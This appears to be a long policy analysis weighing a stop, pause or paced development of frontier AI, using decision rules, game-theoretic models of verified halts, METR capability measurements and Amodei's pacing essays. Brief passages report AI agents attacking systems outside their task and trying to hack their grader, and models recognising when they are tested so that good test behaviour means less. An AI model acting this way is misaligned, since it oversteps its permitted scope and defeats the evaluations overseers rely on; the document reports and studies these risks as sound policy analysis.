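Neither theorem rules out a stop. If the evidence is bad enough, the regulator's own best path is to go no further, so the speed limit is zero. The theorems describe the form of the policy, but the regulator still has to judge how dangerous the technology is. The model also assumes that payoffs are finite and that the regulator can observe and enforce the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limit and how to monitor it.

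In the extended model, safety research can turn a bad technology into a good one over time. This gives a second reason to wait, and an adaptive speed limit is still the best policy in the worst case. Harms are assumed to become no easier to fix as the technology scales up, which is another reason to go slowly at first.

Koh and Sanguanmoo also think the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause seems premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and building them has taught people a great deal. This is a fair point about what people have learned, but a good outcome doesn't prove that the gamble was a good one. In the worked example, building at once has a 90 percent chance of success and is still a mistake.

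### Is useful learning happening?

All of these models assume that people learn about the danger itself, but much of the best recent evidence is about what AI can do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures this with a "time horizon", which is how long a task would take a skilled human if the AI model completes it half of the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks.

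At that pace, the time horizon grows tenfold in a year. By the time a year-long safety study is finished, the newest systems can handle tasks ten times as long as those the studied systems could handle. This favors slower development even if people learn mainly by doing, because they need time to learn from each generation of systems before the next one arrives.

The measurements are also becoming harder to make. METR had to add much longer tasks to keep up with the models, and people need days to attempt them for comparison. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the time horizons by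 a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so an estimate of 27 hours could mean anything from 12 to 62. That is about four months of progress each way, which would be tolerable for a forecast but awkward for a law that took effect at a particular level of capability.

AI models' judgment is harder to score than their software work, and it may matter more for safety. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. So for now, people have to devise the tests for systems that are improving very quickly.

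Some of the most useful evidence never becomes public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Even people who saw the removed evidence could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways. In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a regulator can set a good speed limit without knowing what the company knows, but the limit can respond only to evidence the regulator has. Secrecy could therefore keep the limit too low for a safe technology or too high for a dangerous one.

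Evidence about a model's intentions is harder to gather than evidence about its abilities. Models increasingly suspect when someone is testing them, so good behavior in a test is weaker evidence of good behavior in use. In the worked example, testing is of no benefit if it would miss the danger more than 45 percent of the time. Running more tests helps only if the tests fail for different reasons. Two tests that each catch a dangerous system half of the time will together catch it 75 percent of the time if they are independent, but only half of the time if the system recognizes both whenever it recognizes one.

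During a stop, researchers could keep studying existing models without having to start again with a new generation every few months. They could improve their tests and look for ways to detect deceptive behavior in models. But they would not observe any danger that appears only in more capable systems. The option value of a stop therefore depends on how much people can learn about more capable systems from existing ones.

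## Do precautionary rules favour a stop once its own dangers are counted?

The calculations about learning all began with a probability that AI is dangerous. Many people doubt that anyone can estimate that probability, and some of them want governments to follow a rule that doesn't need one. Such rules seem to favour a stop because they usually focus on the worst outcome, but a rule that ignores probabilities also has to count the bad outcomes of stopping.

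### Choosing without probabilities

Suppose AI is either easy to make safe, safe only if developers take their time, or dangerous whatever anyone does. The payoffs in this table are invented. A payoff of 0 represents the world as it is, and −100 represents a catastrophe.

| Policy | Easy to make safe | Safe only with time | Dangerous whatever anyone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Managed deployment | 8 | 5 | −100 |
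| Full speed | 10 | −100 | −100 |

The simplest rule, maximin, is to choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad. The worst outcome is 0 for a stop and −100 for each of the other two policies, so the stop is the maximin choice.

Minimax regret also counts missed opportunities. A policy's regret in each column is the best payoff in that column minus the policy's own payoff, and the rule is to choose the policy whose greatest regret is smallest. A stop's greatest regret is 10, which arises if AI would have been easy to make safe. The greatest regret is 100 for managed deployment and 105 for full speed, so this rule selects the stop too.

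Neither rule's answer would change if the third column had a probability of one in a trillion. The rules differ in how they treat benefits. No gain could change the choice under maximin, but minimax regret rejects a stop once the missed benefit exceeds the possible loss. In Bostrom's simplest model, success adds 1,360 years to average life expectancy and failure takes away 40, so minimax regret would favour a launch, while maximin would favour never launching.

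Ambiguity aversion, the dislike of unknown odds, lies between these rules and ordinary expected utility. In a version Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler published in 1989, a government gives a range for each probability, values each policy at the least favorable point in the range, and chooses the policy with the highest value. Suppose AI is dangerous with probability p and otherwise safe only with time. Managed deployment is then worth 5 − 105p, which is positive only if p is below 4.8 percent. A government that put p between 1 and 19 percent would use 19 percent and choose a stop.

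### Precautionary principles

Lawyers and philosophers have proposed many versions of a precautionary principle, under which governments should act against a serious danger before scientists are sure of it. One motive, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, is that governments have often ignored early warnings and then suffered damage they could have avoided.

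The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued both for and against precautionary rules. In *Maximin* (2020), he calls maximin a "terrible idea" for most regulation because it is likely to make people worse off, but he allows four exceptions. In two, the worst cases are so probable or so harmful that ordinary cost–benefit analysis would justify removing them anyway. The other two are fat tails and deep uncertainty, and an argument from extreme tails has to rely on these because the first two need no special rule.

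In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) had earlier defended a narrower principle, that when a catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. He gives three reasons: people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a true catastrophe, politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later, and uncertainty about the odds differs from a known risk. The first two reasons support a correction for common mistakes, which a government that already weighed expected losses properly would not need.

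When a harm is irreversible but poorly understood, *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (Sunstein 2006) recommends buying an "option" to prevent it later. Applied to AI, that favours building the means to stop development, a smaller step than stopping it.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) propose a stricter rule in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*. Under this rule, nobody should take an action suspected of risking severe worldwide harm to health or the environment without scientific near-certainty that it is safe, and its supporters must provide the evidence. They base the rule on "ruin" problems, in which a system can fail completely and never recover, and small chances of ruin add up.

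Taleb and his co-authors confine their precautionary rule to specific domains to avoid paralysis. They would severely limit genetically modified crops but exempt nuclear energy, whose harms they consider more limited and better understood. Weitzman found the same crops much less worrying, so the rule's verdict depends heavily on who decides whether a suspicion is strong enough to trigger it. Frontier AI seems to fall under the rule, since few people claim to be nearly certain that it is safe.

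Druzin and colleagues argue that international law already obliges states to act against the risk of extinction from AI. In their view, this duty follows from the right to life together with the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law. It is a duty to regulate, which a government could meet without halting development.

Critics have long said that weak versions of the principle are trivial and strong ones incoherent, a charge that *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* examines. The weak versions rule out very little, because nobody thinks a government needs certainty before it takes any precaution. The strong versions can forbid the precautions themselves, because regulation can also do harm. Sunstein writes in *Paralyzing Principle* that universal precaution would forbid every step, "including no step at all". His *Knightian Uncertainty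 in the Regulatory Context*, which mentions AI as a possible case, identifies three situations in which eliminating the worst case causes serious problems. A stop to AI development could fit all three, since it could impose high risks and costs, give up large benefits or possible "miracles", and create uncertain risks of its own.

Taleb and colleagues' precautionary rule avoids the charge of paralysis as long as only one of the choices can lead to ruin. If a stop could also lead to ruin, the rule would forbid both choices, which is the same difficulty other precautionary rules have.

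### A stop that fails

A fourth possibility is that careful developers could make AI safe, but a stop would lead to a catastrophe by driving the work into secret projects or to reckless rivals. The last two columns of the table below cover all four possibilities.

| Policy | Payoff if a stop would lead to secret or rival development | Worst payoff | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | −100 | −100 | 105 |
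| Managed deployment | 5 | −100 | 100 |
| Full speed | 0 | −100 | 105 |

Maximin now gives a three-way tie. Comparing the second-worst payoffs, a common tiebreaker, favours managed deployment. Minimax regret also selects managed deployment, which has a maximum regret of 100, compared with 105 for the next-best option.

If the loss from a failed stop were 90 instead of 100, its greatest regret would be 95 and both rules would again favour the stop. They reject a stop only if its worst outcome is about as bad as the worst outcome of AI development, so an ordinary failure, such as a lost decade of growth, would not be bad enough.

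Ambiguity aversion can also either favour or oppose a stop. In the next table, the government considers the chance that AI is dangerous whatever anyone does and the chance that a stop would fail. It assigns all the remaining probability to AI that is safe only with time.

| Chance that AI is dangerous | Chance that a stop would fail | Value of a stop | Value of managed deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
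| 10% | 10% | −10 | −5.5 |
| 1 to 19% | 10% | −10 | −15 |
| 1 to 19% | 1 to 19% | −19 | −15 |

The government switches from managed deployment to a stop when it is uncertain about AI, and switches back when it is equally uncertain about the stop. Someone who opposes AI development because its worst case is possible must therefore also count the worst case of a stop, however improbable, or else consider the probabilities of both.

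The fourth possibility also requires that careful developers could make AI safe and reckless ones would not. If AI were deadly whoever built it, a failed stop would end no worse than the other policies, so there would be nothing to regret. Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect AI to be deadly whoever builds it, therefore have little reason to fear a failed stop, far less than people who think safety depends on who builds AI and how carefully.

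### Rivals and secret projects

A stop by one country would probably fail quickly. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped without making other countries follow, someone else would probably catch up in a couple of years.

Bostrom warns that a pause could shift work to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states. If the pause exempted national security, AI development could move into military programs with less outside scrutiny and perhaps less competent safety work. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that the risk depends on market structure, resources and institutions as well as on the technology, all of which a halt would change.

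Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a pause could last between two rival countries. The model starts with a leader that halts alone. Each month, the gap G between the countries shrinks by a + δG, where a is the follower's own research and δG is what it picks up from the leader. If a and δ stay constant, the follower catches up after

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a)

months. In Gan's example, the follower is six months behind and initially owes 81 percent of its progress to the leader's discoveries. As the gap closes it has less left to copy, so it takes 12 months to catch up instead of six.

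If both countries halt, neither falls behind, but each could gain by cheating. Gan assigns a country a payoff of 2.5 if both halt, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it develops AI in secret and the other doesn't find out in time. If the other does find out in time, both race.

1. If d is the chance of detection, cheating is worth d × 1 + (1 − d) × 3.2. This is no better than halting if d is at least 32 percent.
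2. Each country gains 1.5 from a mutual halt, so it will pay no more than that for monitoring. At Gan's assumed cost, this buys an average of one detection for every 18 months of cheating.
3. At that rate, inspectors need 6.9 months to have a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat. The agreement can therefore last only while a secret project would need at least that long to overtake the leader.

Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so a secret project would take less time the later it began. It would need 12 months if it began on the first day, 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. Once the pause has lasted 18.9 months, a new secret project would need less than 6.9 months, and from then on neither country would pay for enough monitoring.

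| Change to the example | Last month in which the agreement can work |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | It cannot start |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It cannot start |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
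| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |

The example is a three-year pause. After month 31.8, a secret project would not have enough time to overtake the leader before development resumes. Plan A, the slowdown proposed by the AI Futures Project, includes a five-year pause from 2035 to 2040, so it would need cheaper monitoring or other safeguards, and a stop with no end date would need even more.

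Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring costs as illustrations, so the months calculated from them are not forecasts. The model's standard for success is also low. A 32 percent chance of detection is enough to make cheating unattractive on average, but a country that cheated anyway would succeed 68 percent of the time. That is a poor safeguard if one success could end in extinction. Reducing the cheater's chance of success to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, which even at the start of the pause would cost more than three times what either country would pay.

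The agreement becomes more fragile when Gan uses the much higher risks in the scenario behind the model, where a race carries an 80 percent chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than race, so its threat to restart is not credible until safety research has made a race more survivable. The agreement works only between months 6.1 and 10.4. If full-speed development carries a 25 percent risk instead, the threat is credible from the start, but a halt brings so little benefit that the agreement lasts only a few days.

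### Can chip controls stop the clock?

In Gan's model, the time available for detection shrinks only because computing power grows. An agreement that also froze each country's stock of advanced chips would remove that cause. The remaining danger would come from hidden chips, better algorithms and changes in what each government wants.

Scher and colleagues also base their reply on controlling chips, because frontier development takes thousands of expensive, specialized chips that few companies can make. Under the draft treaty, intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips using supply records, electricity use, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check how their owners used them. The treaty would also restrict research on algorithms, because better algorithms could make chip limits useless. Countries that refused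 to join could face sanctions, and members could disrupt a dangerous project directly.

Direct disruption makes secret development less likely to succeed, but adds a danger of war that the payoff table leaves out. Scher and colleagues think the treaty would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, though they acknowledge that the political will doesn't exist. They also warn that faster algorithms or more widely available hardware could make verification harder, which they treat as a reason to act early.

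These replies are persuasive against the claim that a halt is impossible to enforce, but they don't rule out the fourth possibility, because no inspection regime finds everything. A treaty that covered nearly all advanced chips would still make secret development far less likely than a halt by one country would. A rule based only on worst cases leaves out this difference in likelihood, which is a good reason not to use it to choose between the treaty and a one-country halt.

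### Faster progress after a halt

Chips accumulated during a halt could also make the restart more dangerous. Bostrom describes a pause in which hardware and algorithms keep improving, so AI advances explosively once the pause ends. In a more extreme version, the pause lasts until people can run dangerous systems on home computers, and nobody can control those systems.

Gan's model accounts for growth in computing power, which doubles every six months and so increases 64-fold in three years. Because returns diminish, this makes research at a given level of capability only eight times as fast. Longer mutual pauses still reduce the risk in the model.

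| Length of the mutual pause | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None (both countries race) | 80% |
| 12 months | 27% |
| 24 months | 7% |
| 36 months | 2.3% |

This happens because safety research continues during the pause, and Gan assumes that a year of it removes about 64 percent of the danger at every later stage. The assumption matters a great deal. In a related case where the leader pauses alone for 12 months, the risk is 29 percent if it moves the computing power from capability research into safety, but 71 percent if it sells all of it to customers and does no safety research.

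The table also assumes that the first country to reach the most advanced AI ends the danger from the other, for instance by defending everyone against its rival's systems. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it has finished, the risk after a 24-month mutual pause is 79 percent instead of 7 percent. Accumulated chips alone therefore don't make a halt worse than a race, but a halt may achieve very little if it produces little safety research or leaves a careless rival to finish afterwards.

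### Dangers that a stop leaves in place

About 170,000 people die every day, according to Bostrom, and advanced AI might prevent many of those deaths. Preventing them belongs among the benefits of AI in the payoff table, not under the fourth possibility, because a stop would leave those people no worse off than they are now. But if a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic ended humanity and AI could have prevented it, a stop would have led to an outcome as bad as any in the table.

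In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) study how the speed of progress affects such risks. They distinguish state risk, which comes from having a technology, from transition risk, which comes from developing it. A world with nuclear weapons faces state risk every year, while an experiment that might go wrong creates transition risk once.

With state risk, the hazard δ depends on the level of technology, A. The total risk is the hazard added up over all the time spent at each level:

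∫ δ(A) / (dA/dt) dA

Faster progress reduces the total hazard because people spend less time at each dangerous level. If progress stops for good at a level with any hazard, the total grows without limit and a catastrophe eventually becomes certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a present hazard of about 0.1 percent a year. The next table shows how many years at a given hazard add up to the same total risk as a single launch of advanced AI.

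| Risk from launching AI | Years at a hazard of 0.1% a year | Years at a hazard of 0.01% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 101 |
| 5% | 51 | 513 |
| 10% | 105 | 1,054 |
| 50% | 693 | 6,931 |

Suppose successful AI would remove all other hazards to humanity's survival, and a halt would cut the risk that launching it destroys humanity from 10 to 5 percent. If those other hazards have a 0.1 percent chance of destroying humanity each year, the halt improves humanity's chance of survival as long as it lasts less than 54 years. State risk, the danger that accumulates while we wait, is therefore a strong objection to a permanent stop but a weak one to a halt of ten or twenty years. The objection is weaker still if AI would remove only some of the other hazards.

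Stopping can be the safest choice when there is transition risk, which comes from the experiments that advance a technology. If each experiment is equally dangerous whenever people run it, the speed of progress doesn't change the total risk, but a permanent stop avoids all later experiments. If running many experiments at once makes each more dangerous, going slowly also helps. AI seems to involve risk both from training stronger systems and from having powerful ones, and Gan assumes that each accounts for half the danger.

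Trammell and Aschenbrenner add that richer societies spend more on safety. If η is above 1, the hazard in their model rises at first, then falls quickly enough for humanity to have a chance of surviving indefinitely. Growth brings that safer period closer, but the effect is small in their main example, where a sudden ten-year jump in technology raises the chance of survival from about 65 to 65.7 percent. In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero and may easily be high.

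Critics doubt that wealth would bring safety. One participant in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, an earlier version of the model, argued that countries build dangerous technology because they fear their rivals, and that this fear doesn't fade as they grow richer. A commenter in another discussion, *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, pointed out that if the risk is low today but will peak very high, stagnation might be better than continuing to grow. People who want to stop AI development think those conditions hold.

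The result about stagnation also concerns technology as a whole. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that it doesn't cover speeding up or slowing down a single technology, and that they are not arguing against regulating dangerous technologies. During a stop to frontier AI, people could still develop vaccines, improve the detection of new diseases and negotiate over nuclear weapons, with help from existing AI. A permanent stop would be fatal only if these efforts never reduced the remaining hazard far enough.

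### Concentrated power and permanence

Enforcing a stop would give somebody the power to inspect data centers and forbid research around the world. Bostrom fears that this could push the future in a totalitarian direction. A dictatorship that nobody could remove might be nearly as bad as extinction, so this is another way the worst outcome of a stop could match that of AI.

Scher and colleagues think continued AI development creates a greater risk of authoritarian rule than the treaty they propose would, because AI could give a small group unprecedented means of surveillance and control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) compares this and other dangers across four possible futures.

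| Future | Loss of control over AI | Misuse | War | Lasting bad government |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| International halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government races to lead | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies continue with light regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Countries threaten to sabotage each other's AI | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgments of two people who favor a halt, and the low rating for war assumes that the major powers cooperate. Still, even these supporters don't regard a halt as harmless, since they rate it no better than light regulation on lasting bad government.

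A stop could also become permanent through inertia. Bostrom imagines a brief moratorium that governments keep extending, or that turns into a permanent ban nobody intended. The institutions enforcing it would have reasons to preserve themselves, and people might never agree that AI was safe enough. Barnett and Scher would lift a halt once researchers had "justified confidence" that development could resume without catastrophic risk. That standard is close to the near-certainty that Taleb and colleagues require. A government could reduce the risk of an unintended permanent halt by deciding in advance what evidence would end it and who would judge that evidence.

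Barnett and Scher also argue for a more modest step, which they call an Off Switch. This is the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure that governments would need to halt AI development whenever they chose. They argue that people who disagree about whether to stop should still agree that humanity ought to be able to. The same infrastructure could help against terrorists and others who misuse AI.

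An Off Switch, the capacity to halt AI development if needed, fits Sunstein's advice to spend something now to keep the option of preventing irreversible harm later, and it leaves AI's benefits available in the meantime. It would also let governments avoid pausing too early, which Bostrom warns could seem pointless and make people less willing to pause later. But it requires most of the inspection and chip tracking that a stop does, so it carries some of the same risk of concentrated power. It would also stop working if dangerous systems came to need only a few ordinary chips, because it relies on controlling large data centers.

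## What must managed deployment achieve to be better than a stop?

With an Off Switch, a government could let AI development continue and halt it later. To be better than halting now, development under limits has to reduce the chance of catastrophe enough that the benefits justify the remaining risk, and do so before the most dangerous systems arrive. If it doesn't, someone has to notice and halt the work while a halt can still help.

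Jones's model gives a rough estimate of how low the risk must be. At η = 2, the highest acceptable risk is 4.9 percent if AI only speeds up growth and 29 percent if it also halves the death rate. Here those thresholds apply to the extra risk of development compared with a permanent stop, since a stop has dangers of its own.

### Four ways to slow down

In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development in case that became necessary. The signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist (Fortune, 2026). About a week later, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed four ways to slow development.

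| Option | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | All computing power serves outside customers | Companies could stockpile training data for later |
| Minimum shares of computing power | 70% for outside customers, 25% for published safety research | Most of the extra time comes early, when it is worth least |
| Delayed use of models for research | Only models at least nine months old may help with AI research | Auditors must judge what counts as AI research |
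| Cap on risk | Each company may cause at most a 1% existential risk per month | Relies on subjective estimates that companies and governments could influence |

The AI Futures Project would start with the pause, because it needs the least preparation, and work towards the risk cap, which it considers the best option if someone can run it competently. Companies would have to publish their safety research because regulators can't easily distinguish it from capabilities research. A company that secretly used the share reserved for safety to improve its models would pay the full cost and have to share the results with its competitors.

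The 1 percent cap comes from an example in which AI, developed at full speed, takes 18 months to get from automating all software engineering to beating top experts at virtually every intellectual task, with a 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The AI Futures Project guesses that risk caps could reduce the chance of takeover to about 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China. Divided among three companies, that is roughly 1 percent per company per month.

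A cap on monthly risk doesn't limit the total risk unless the number of months is also limited. If three companies each run a 1 percent risk each month for 18 months, the total risk is 42 percent. If the cap slows them down so that the same progress takes 30 months, the total could reach 60 percent. The AI Futures Project admits that the cap is enormously high compared with US aviation rules, which allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

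A 40 percent risk would fail both of Jones's thresholds. The AI Futures Project presents that risk as what the United States might achieve without China's cooperation. The group estimates the American lead at four to eight months and thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, because much of China's progress comes from copying them. The group would prefer an international agreement because it could provide years or decades of extra time.

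Its members disagree about whether to slow down sharply now, but they all want to do so once AI can automate software engineering. Their median forecasts for that range from 2027 to 2030. The think tank IFP also favors preparing to slow AI down, but warns that "pacing" could mean many different policies and that nobody should take a decision to slow down lightly.

### Amodei's case for pacing

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm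 could take over much of the internet.

He thinks a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when AI models were too weak to show the behavior that researchers needed to study. Today's models do show it, so he believes an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. But he wants companies to train new models more slowly rather than stop.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states might build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe this. The worry about authoritarian states is a good objection to one country halting alone, but a much weaker objection to a verified mutual halt. Whether people can build AI safely is the point in dispute, and Mowshowitz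 (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts it without arguing for it.

Amodei also objects to treating AI as a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. That is true, but it doesn't settle whether they should reduce the risk before continuing development or during it.

The November essay proposes a law for the leading companies. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarizes its main parts and the steps Anthropic has already taken:

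- Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days for the law, and Anthropic has adopted 14 days.
- Companies could not train or deploy more capable models without matching gains in safety and security. Anthropic has postponed the main training of its next model from November to at least January, and is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work.
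- Government testers or licensed outsiders could block both the release of a model and training inside the company. Anthropic has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14 days absurdly short. He assumes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from extremely capable AI. Six waits of 14 days would then total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months. The real delay would be shorter in both cases, since researchers could keep using older models while they waited. The AI Futures Project's nine-month delay is the same kind of rule, but about 20 times as long as Anthropic's 14 days.

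### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

Amodei assumes that an extra year or two of safety research would make AI much safer. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out how productive that research would have to be.

In the model, a company divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate all software engineering, to 1, when it beats top experts at virtually everything. The monthly hazard is

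[h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

h(F) is the danger of operating a model of capability F, and k(F) is the danger of each step to a stronger one. S is the stock of safety knowledge, which reduces both dangers and continues to do so for later models. Adding ln 2 to S halves the hazard.

Gan tests whether a regulator could keep two promises at once. The first is that the total hazard will never exceed about 4.9 percent a month, or 1.6 percent for each of three companies. The second is that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake the company.

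1. Without safety knowledge, just operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling. At that rate, a catastrophe would happen within a month 94 percent of the time.
2. Reducing the hazard by a factor of 57 takes about 5.8 halvings.
3. If all computing power goes to safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the company needs at least 17.2 months.
4. Development takes 18 months at full speed and the deadline allows 12 more, which makes 30.
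5. If safety research is less than 17.2/30, or about 0.57, times as productive as assumed, nobody can keep both promises.

Passing this test isn't enough, because a company that devotes everything to safety research never develops the final model. Gan therefore proposes a plan in which the company devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year. By then it has four times as much, so it can follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. The rest goes to safety research, and customers get nothing until month 30. Under this plan, the company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan can't say whether any plan would work.

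| Plan | Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe | Loss of services over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 1 | 75% | none |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power for safety | 0.69 | 8% | 13% |
| The same plan | 1 | 2% | 13% |
| Cheapest plan of this kind that keeps both promises | 1 | 8% | 4.1% |

The 13 percent loss looks modest because computing power grows so quickly that most of the five-year value comes near the end. But customers would get none of the value in the first two years. A company is unlikely to accept that voluntarily, and people would get no medical or scientific help from its existing AI during that time.

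### How far to trust the 8 percent

The inputs are all estimates, and nobody knows how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe. The AI Futures Project guessed that risk caps would cut the danger from 75 to 40 percent, but it offered those numbers only as an example and said it was highly uncertain. Gan used them anyway, treated the caps as a 12-month pause, and calculated that an ordinary month of safety research must remove 8.3 percent of all later hazard.

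The 75 percent figure matters less than it seems. If the full-speed risk were 10 percent and safety research were just as productive, the plan that leaves an 8 percent risk would instead leave about 0.6 percent. The ceiling would fall in proportion, and the 0.57 requirement would stay the same.

A more worrying assumption is that what researchers learn from weak models still applies to strong ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless as capability rises, the plan in the table needs safety research to be more productive than Gan assumed. That knowledge might well lose its value if some dangers appear only in more capable systems.

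A permanent stop would also carry some risk in this model if people kept using the AI they already had. Suppose development stops for good once AI can automate software engineering, and companies keep spending their usual 5 percent of computing power on safety research. On Gan's figures, the total risk from then on is about 4 percent if the productivity of safety research is 0.69, and just under 3 percent if it is 1. Under the development plan, the risks are 8 and 2 percent respectively.

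By this comparison, development adds only about 4 points of risk at the lower productivity, just within Jones's threshold for faster growth alone. But the comparison favors development, because Gan assumes the danger ends once the final model is complete. A stop that also withdrew the newest models would be safer than one that left them in use.

### When the model favors a stop

A regulator who can't rule out a productivity below 0.57 has to accept a higher ceiling or a longer delay, unless researchers find a better way to make AI safe or a less dangerous design for the final model. Keeping the ceiling and abandoning the deadline is a stop, because development must then wait until safety research has made it safe enough, however long that takes.

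The same five steps show how much a longer delay would help. The table gives the lowest productivity at which it is possible to keep both promises.

| Ceiling on the total hazard | 1 year of delay | 3 years of delay | 10 years of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9% a month | 0.57 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
| 0.49% a month | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

The rival limits the delay to one year, so a verified mutual halt could make safety possible even if safety research were several times less productive than Gan assumed. At the assumed productivity, each tenfold reduction in the ceiling takes almost ten more months of research, so no amount of research could meet the ceiling of zero that an infinite loss would require.

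If the ceiling on risk is 0.049 percent a month, even the first model in the scenario is too dangerous to operate. Halting development would not bring the risk under that ceiling because the model is already in use, so the company would have to withdraw it.

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down can be worse than full speed because the company spends more months operating dangerous models. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares of computing power raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, and a long delay in using new models for research raises it by 16.8. A regulator who believed that safety research was useless should therefore prefer a stop to gradual development, and might even prefer full speed to going slowly.

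Timing matters too. Ignoring the growth in computing power, a short pause reduces the total risk when

m × A > w

where m is the safety knowledge gained per month, A is the hazard still to come, added up over the remaining months, and w is the monthly hazard of operating the current model. At the start of the scenario, m × A is about 0.119 and w is only 0.002, so a pause is very worthwhile. After about month 16 of the 18, a pause that leaves the latest model in use makes matters worse. By then the model is very dangerous, and little development remains for the new knowledge to protect.

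If development continues at full speed, three quarters of the danger comes in the last three months. Anyone who plans to continue until the danger is obvious and then halt would have to act within weeks. Waiting for better models to study has some value, as Amodei argues, but less than one might expect. If safety research became three times as productive over the period and half of what was learned early became useless, the best time to start a 12-month pause would be month 9. That would leave a 27 percent risk, compared with 30 percent for a pause at the start.

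### Would a company actually halt?

Gan's model assumes that the company follows the rules. Anthropic's record is some evidence about whether companies would. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Next Web says the organizers of a November statement cited that decision when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company".

Amodei's later essays explain that Anthropic won't stop alone because others, including authoritarian states, would continue, and Anthropic would lose influence over how the rest of the industry behaves. If companies slowed down together, they could do the safety work without giving up their commercial position. This is a reasonable argument against a one-company halt, but it also means nobody can rely on a single company to stop when managed deployment fails, unless a government makes its competitors stop too.

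Anthropic has also been slow to acknowledge how much AI was speeding up its research. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small, poorly framed staff survey. In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic was less certain in the private version and called a speed-up above 2 plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators.

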